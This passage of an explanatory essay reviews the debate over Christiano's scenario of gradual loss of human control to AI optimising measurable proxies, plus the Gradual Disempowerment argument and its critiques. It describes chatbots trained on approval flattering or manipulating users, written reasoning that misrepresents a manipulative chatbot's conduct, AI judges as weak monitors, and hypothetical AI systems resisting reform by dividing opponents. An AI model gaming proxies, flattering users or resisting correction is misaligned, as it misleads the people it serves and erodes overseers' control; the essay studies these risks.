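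The argument builds on this contrast:

1. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure soon, such as winning a vote.
2. Machine learning widens this advantage, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.
3. Institutions give AI systems measurable proxies, which eventually come apart from what they stood for. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers. Police forces make people feel safer by hiding their own failures. Investors who want to improve the world get advisers who convince them that they are doing so.
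4. For a time, people spot these problems and improve the proxies. As the system grows more complex, this job also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so it too comes to depend on trial and error towards a measurable goal.
5. Millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals then work against any large-scale reform. People lose control, but there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

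Many operators already work the way the first step describes. Meta's seven-day tests could show which version of a chat character kept people talking, but not which one was good for them. The other steps are more controversial.

### Does AI favour goals that are easy to measure?

Christiano later explained that he was predicting only that AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, not that competition would become fiercer. This could matter a great deal over time. In an invented example, organisations with measurable goals start with half of an economy's resources. Their resources grow by 5% a year and everyone else's by 3%, so after 20 years they have about 60% of the total. If AI raises their growth to 13% and does nothing for the others, they have 86%.

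The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that chasing a metric brings this kind of success. He argued that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that survival and long-term earnings are measurable too. Ngo's point is a good answer to the problem of delay, because a company that misjudges its own future will suffer for it. But it doesn't help where the company's interests differ from its customers', since a company can profit for decades from advice that serves its customers badly.

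Ngo first took the argument to be about narrow AI systems, which do one measurable task and understand little else. Ngo argued that such systems could hardly plan extortion or suppress surveys over many months, and that a system that could would be general enough to follow vaguer instructions. Christiano answered that he hadn't meant narrow systems. Ngo then added a note to the critique withdrawing full endorsement of that section, and became much more sympathetic to the argument.

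They still disagreed about how skills transfer from quick tasks to slow ones. Few useful long-term tasks give feedback fast enough for training, so Ngo expected developers to train AI on quick tasks and rely on its skills carrying over. New employees routinely follow loosely worded instructions without having practised the job a thousand times. An AI system that had learned to follow instructions could likewise do so when working on a ten-year plan, without specially favouring whatever is easy to measure.

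Christiano agreed that skills might well transfer, but he was unsure which aim would. In training, a system that does what people ask and a system that does what people will rate highly get almost the same scores. Either aim could carry over to longer tasks, and even a year of good results might not show which one the system had learned. Ngo thought a system would more naturally learn to follow instructions, because early in training it receives instructions constantly but has little information about the people rating it. Christiano put the chance of a good outcome, if developers really tried, between 25% and 75%.

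Current models support Ngo's claim about skills. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan can get a clear account of what it will cost over ten years, although nobody trained the model by waiting ten years to see how its advice turned out. But operators select models partly on short-term results, and this can change what a capable model reports. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots, for example, seemed to have the facts but reported them less often after training on immediate approval. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the second step, in which selecting on quick results can turn a capable adviser towards pleasing people, though other training signals can limit this.

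In 2019 a forum user writing as Grue_Slinky asked why measurability should matter more than AI's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data and its poor grasp of cause and effect. One answer is that better models can overcome those weaknesses on their own. But even when a model reasons well from little data, its operator still has to find out which of two versions gives better pension advice.

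### Do proxies drift far enough to matter?

Grue_Slinky's main objection was that people usually apply new methods too widely, quickly notice where they fail, and stop. Grue_Slinky gave the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of planning problems. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried a few more times, then went back to a common-sense diet.

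The right to refuse a recommendation protects people only from advice that they can tell is bad. Someone argued that Dantzig was safe because he could ignore the computer's recommendations, whereas Christiano's systems would act with some independence. By this reasoning, advisory AI should be among the safer kinds. But Dantzig could also see that the computer's diet was absurd. The people who received flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated it highly and didn't recognise the flattery.

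Grue_Slinky also saw no sign in 2019 that Christiano's scenario was unfolding. There are now clear cases in which AI training improved a proxy measure at the expense of the intended goal, including the GPT-4o update and the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users. These cases still fall far short of the society-wide failure Christiano described. OpenAI recognised the update's failure two days after the rollout, and short-term and long-term results on online platforms seldom move in opposite directions.

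A proxy can also diverge widely from its goal and still do some good. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' pay and promotion. Reported crime in New York was down 80% in one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke, whose source is a podcast, thinks CompStat may still have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, because other successful reforms began at the same time and officers treated some people unjustly to improve their figures. The case supports the claim that proxies diverge from their goals, but also shows that people can discover the divergence.

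Another of Clarke's examples is software that predicts crime and is biased against people of colour. Clarke argues that police departments keep using it because it helps them meet their targets cheaply. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's essay, wasn't sure that this was a case of short-term thinking. If the software reduced both crime and costs, people might prefer it on reflection to human officers, who are also biased. Clarke accepted the point but added that using the software now might make it harder to remove later, when such systems are more powerful. Shah's objection weakens the example but not the general claim. Showing that a proxy has failed requires both finding a fault in the system that uses it and comparing that system with the realistic alternative.

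Even if many proxies drift, they might drift in different directions. Ngo expected the efforts of millions of AI systems with simple goals to mostly cancel out. Whether they do depends on how much the systems have in common. If $n$ advisers each push society by one unit in an independent random direction, their combined push is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ units. If they also share a bias of $b$ units in one direction, that adds $bn$ units. With a million advisers, the random pushes combine to about 1,000 units, while a shared bias of 0.01 units adds 10,000.

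Chatbots seem to share some leanings, such as the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in models from several companies. Nobody has measured how this affects a whole society, and a tendency to take the user's side could have opposite effects on two people in the same dispute. But because chatbots are trained in similar ways on similar ratings, it isn't safe to assume that their errors will cancel out.

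### Could people keep repairing the proxies?

Operators do repair their proxies. YouTube added watch time to its ranking when clicks proved misleading, and OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy. Ngo thought automation would make such repairs easier, because an automated economy would produce far more data than today's central planners have, along with better tools for analysing it. For the repairs to fail, people would have to know so little about the economy that they missed a disaster.

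Clarke worried that AI systems would be harder to inspect than the institutions they replaced, so tampering like that found in CompStat might stay hidden. Shah replied that researchers can examine an AI system's workings much more closely than a human brain, so replacing individual people with AI needn't make an institution more opaque, although replacing a whole institution with one system might. Another commenter pointed out that it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page than to find out why Facebook's algorithm chose a post. They also imagined an AI adviser to a chief executive and another to a regulator influencing each other in ways that nobody could follow. Shah thought this unlikely, because developers would probably train such systems to communicate in ordinary language.

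Shah was right about the language, but readable text doesn't always accurately describe what a system is doing. Williams and colleagues found this when they read a manipulative chatbot's written reasoning. Operators also increasingly use AI to check AI, which is an early form of the dependence Christiano describes. Such a check can become another flawed proxy, like the easily swayed AI judge in Wahi's example.

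People can still test an AI judge against human experts or later results, which is how researchers find such flaws. It is a conjecture that repairs will one day become too complex for people to direct. Whether this happens depends on how fast the systems change and whether anyone keeps paying for independent checks once AI judges are much cheaper.

### What would make the damage irreversible?

A society that noticed its mistake could simply change course, so Christiano's argument also needs a reason why it wouldn't. Clarke suggests five.

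Competition could stop anyone from acting alone, since a company or government that gave up a useful but harmful system would fall behind. Those who profit from the systems could lobby against regulation, as five large oil companies did when they spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010. People could also be unsure whether anything was wrong, because the figures that AI systems had worked to improve would all look good. These three problems mainly cause delay. The damage becomes permanent if society can no longer function without the systems, or if the systems themselves resist change. Shah considered dependence and resistance the most important of these five factors.

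Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools in return for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future, and the Māori have never regained their earlier position.

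The example shows how a series of bargains, each sensible at the time, can lead to an irreversible loss. An observer who judged the early trades by their immediate results would have approved of them. But the settlers wanted land and were willing to fight for it. The analogy therefore depends on the assumption that AI systems would resist people who tried to take back control, which is the part that most needs evidence.

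Clarke thinks resistance would depend on how general the systems were. An AI police service that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day wouldn't plan a long campaign against reform, though it might better protect people who didn't complain. A more general system might divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives. No deployed adviser is known to have done anything like this, and people in the debate over training horizons disagree about whether ordinary training would produce such behaviour.

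Dependence is easier to imagine, because it requires no hostile aims. Clarke compares AI to electricity, which people would be very unlikely to give up even if research showed that it would harm the distant future. Farming may be an older example. It arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, but farming communities grew too large to go back to hunting and gathering, and probably forgot some of the skills they would have needed. If AI systems replaced most doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools might close. So far, the evidence that doctors lose skills after months of using AI is mixed, and a hospital can still switch the software off.

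Clarke chose cases in which people got stuck, and suggested that future research look for cases in which they didn't. Without those, the examples show that lasting damage is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. Shah's summary of the essay also left open how bad the result would be, and Clarke's list of outcomes ranges from slow extinction to a world better than today's in which people control only part of their future.

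### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers who can afford their products. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly.

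They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can often ignore their citizens. Taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone else, the obvious remedy, would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would help them grow further.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Elections would continue, but voters and politicians would have less influence over what happened. This could happen even if the advice were good, so better long-term metrics for advisers wouldn't prevent it. The problem would be worse if the advisers were also trained to please, because politicians would then hear less about failing policies.

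The argument is coherent, but almost all of it is about the future. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but report no measurements. The oil states show that governments can neglect people they don't need, but not that democracies with long-established institutions would do the same.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers and include feedback that worsens the problem but hardly any that restrains it. People have fought disruptive technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and striking screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

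This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, though Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and warns that social conflict over AI could be very disruptive. The objection is stronger for harms that people notice, such as losing a job, because they can organise against them. People may see nothing to protest about if their advisers have gradually made them more certain of their own opinions.

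Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, published in August 2025, accepts that most people could lose power but questions whether everyone would. Even if wages vanished, the income from AI would go to the people who owned it, and governments could tax it. The more likely result would be a small elite with enormous power. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and they would have strong reasons to avoid losing control. If their AI systems were truthful, those systems would warn them in time and help them cooperate. The critique roughly estimates that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

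Kulveit and colleagues don't fully answer this, and rule by a tiny elite does seem the more likely outcome if AI systems reliably serve their owners. But the difference may be little comfort to everyone outside that elite.

The objection also depends on leaders having truthful advisers and listening to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which they might not. Companies sell AI that flatters its users in increasingly subtle ways, and most people come to prefer systems that play down long-term risks. These systems remain accurate on questions that users can check, so they seem trustworthy, and their users dismiss warnings from people with more truthful AI. The scenario is speculative, but it doesn't require an AI system that seeks power, only operators who keep choosing advisers by users' immediate reactions and users who can't tell what those advisers have left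 out.
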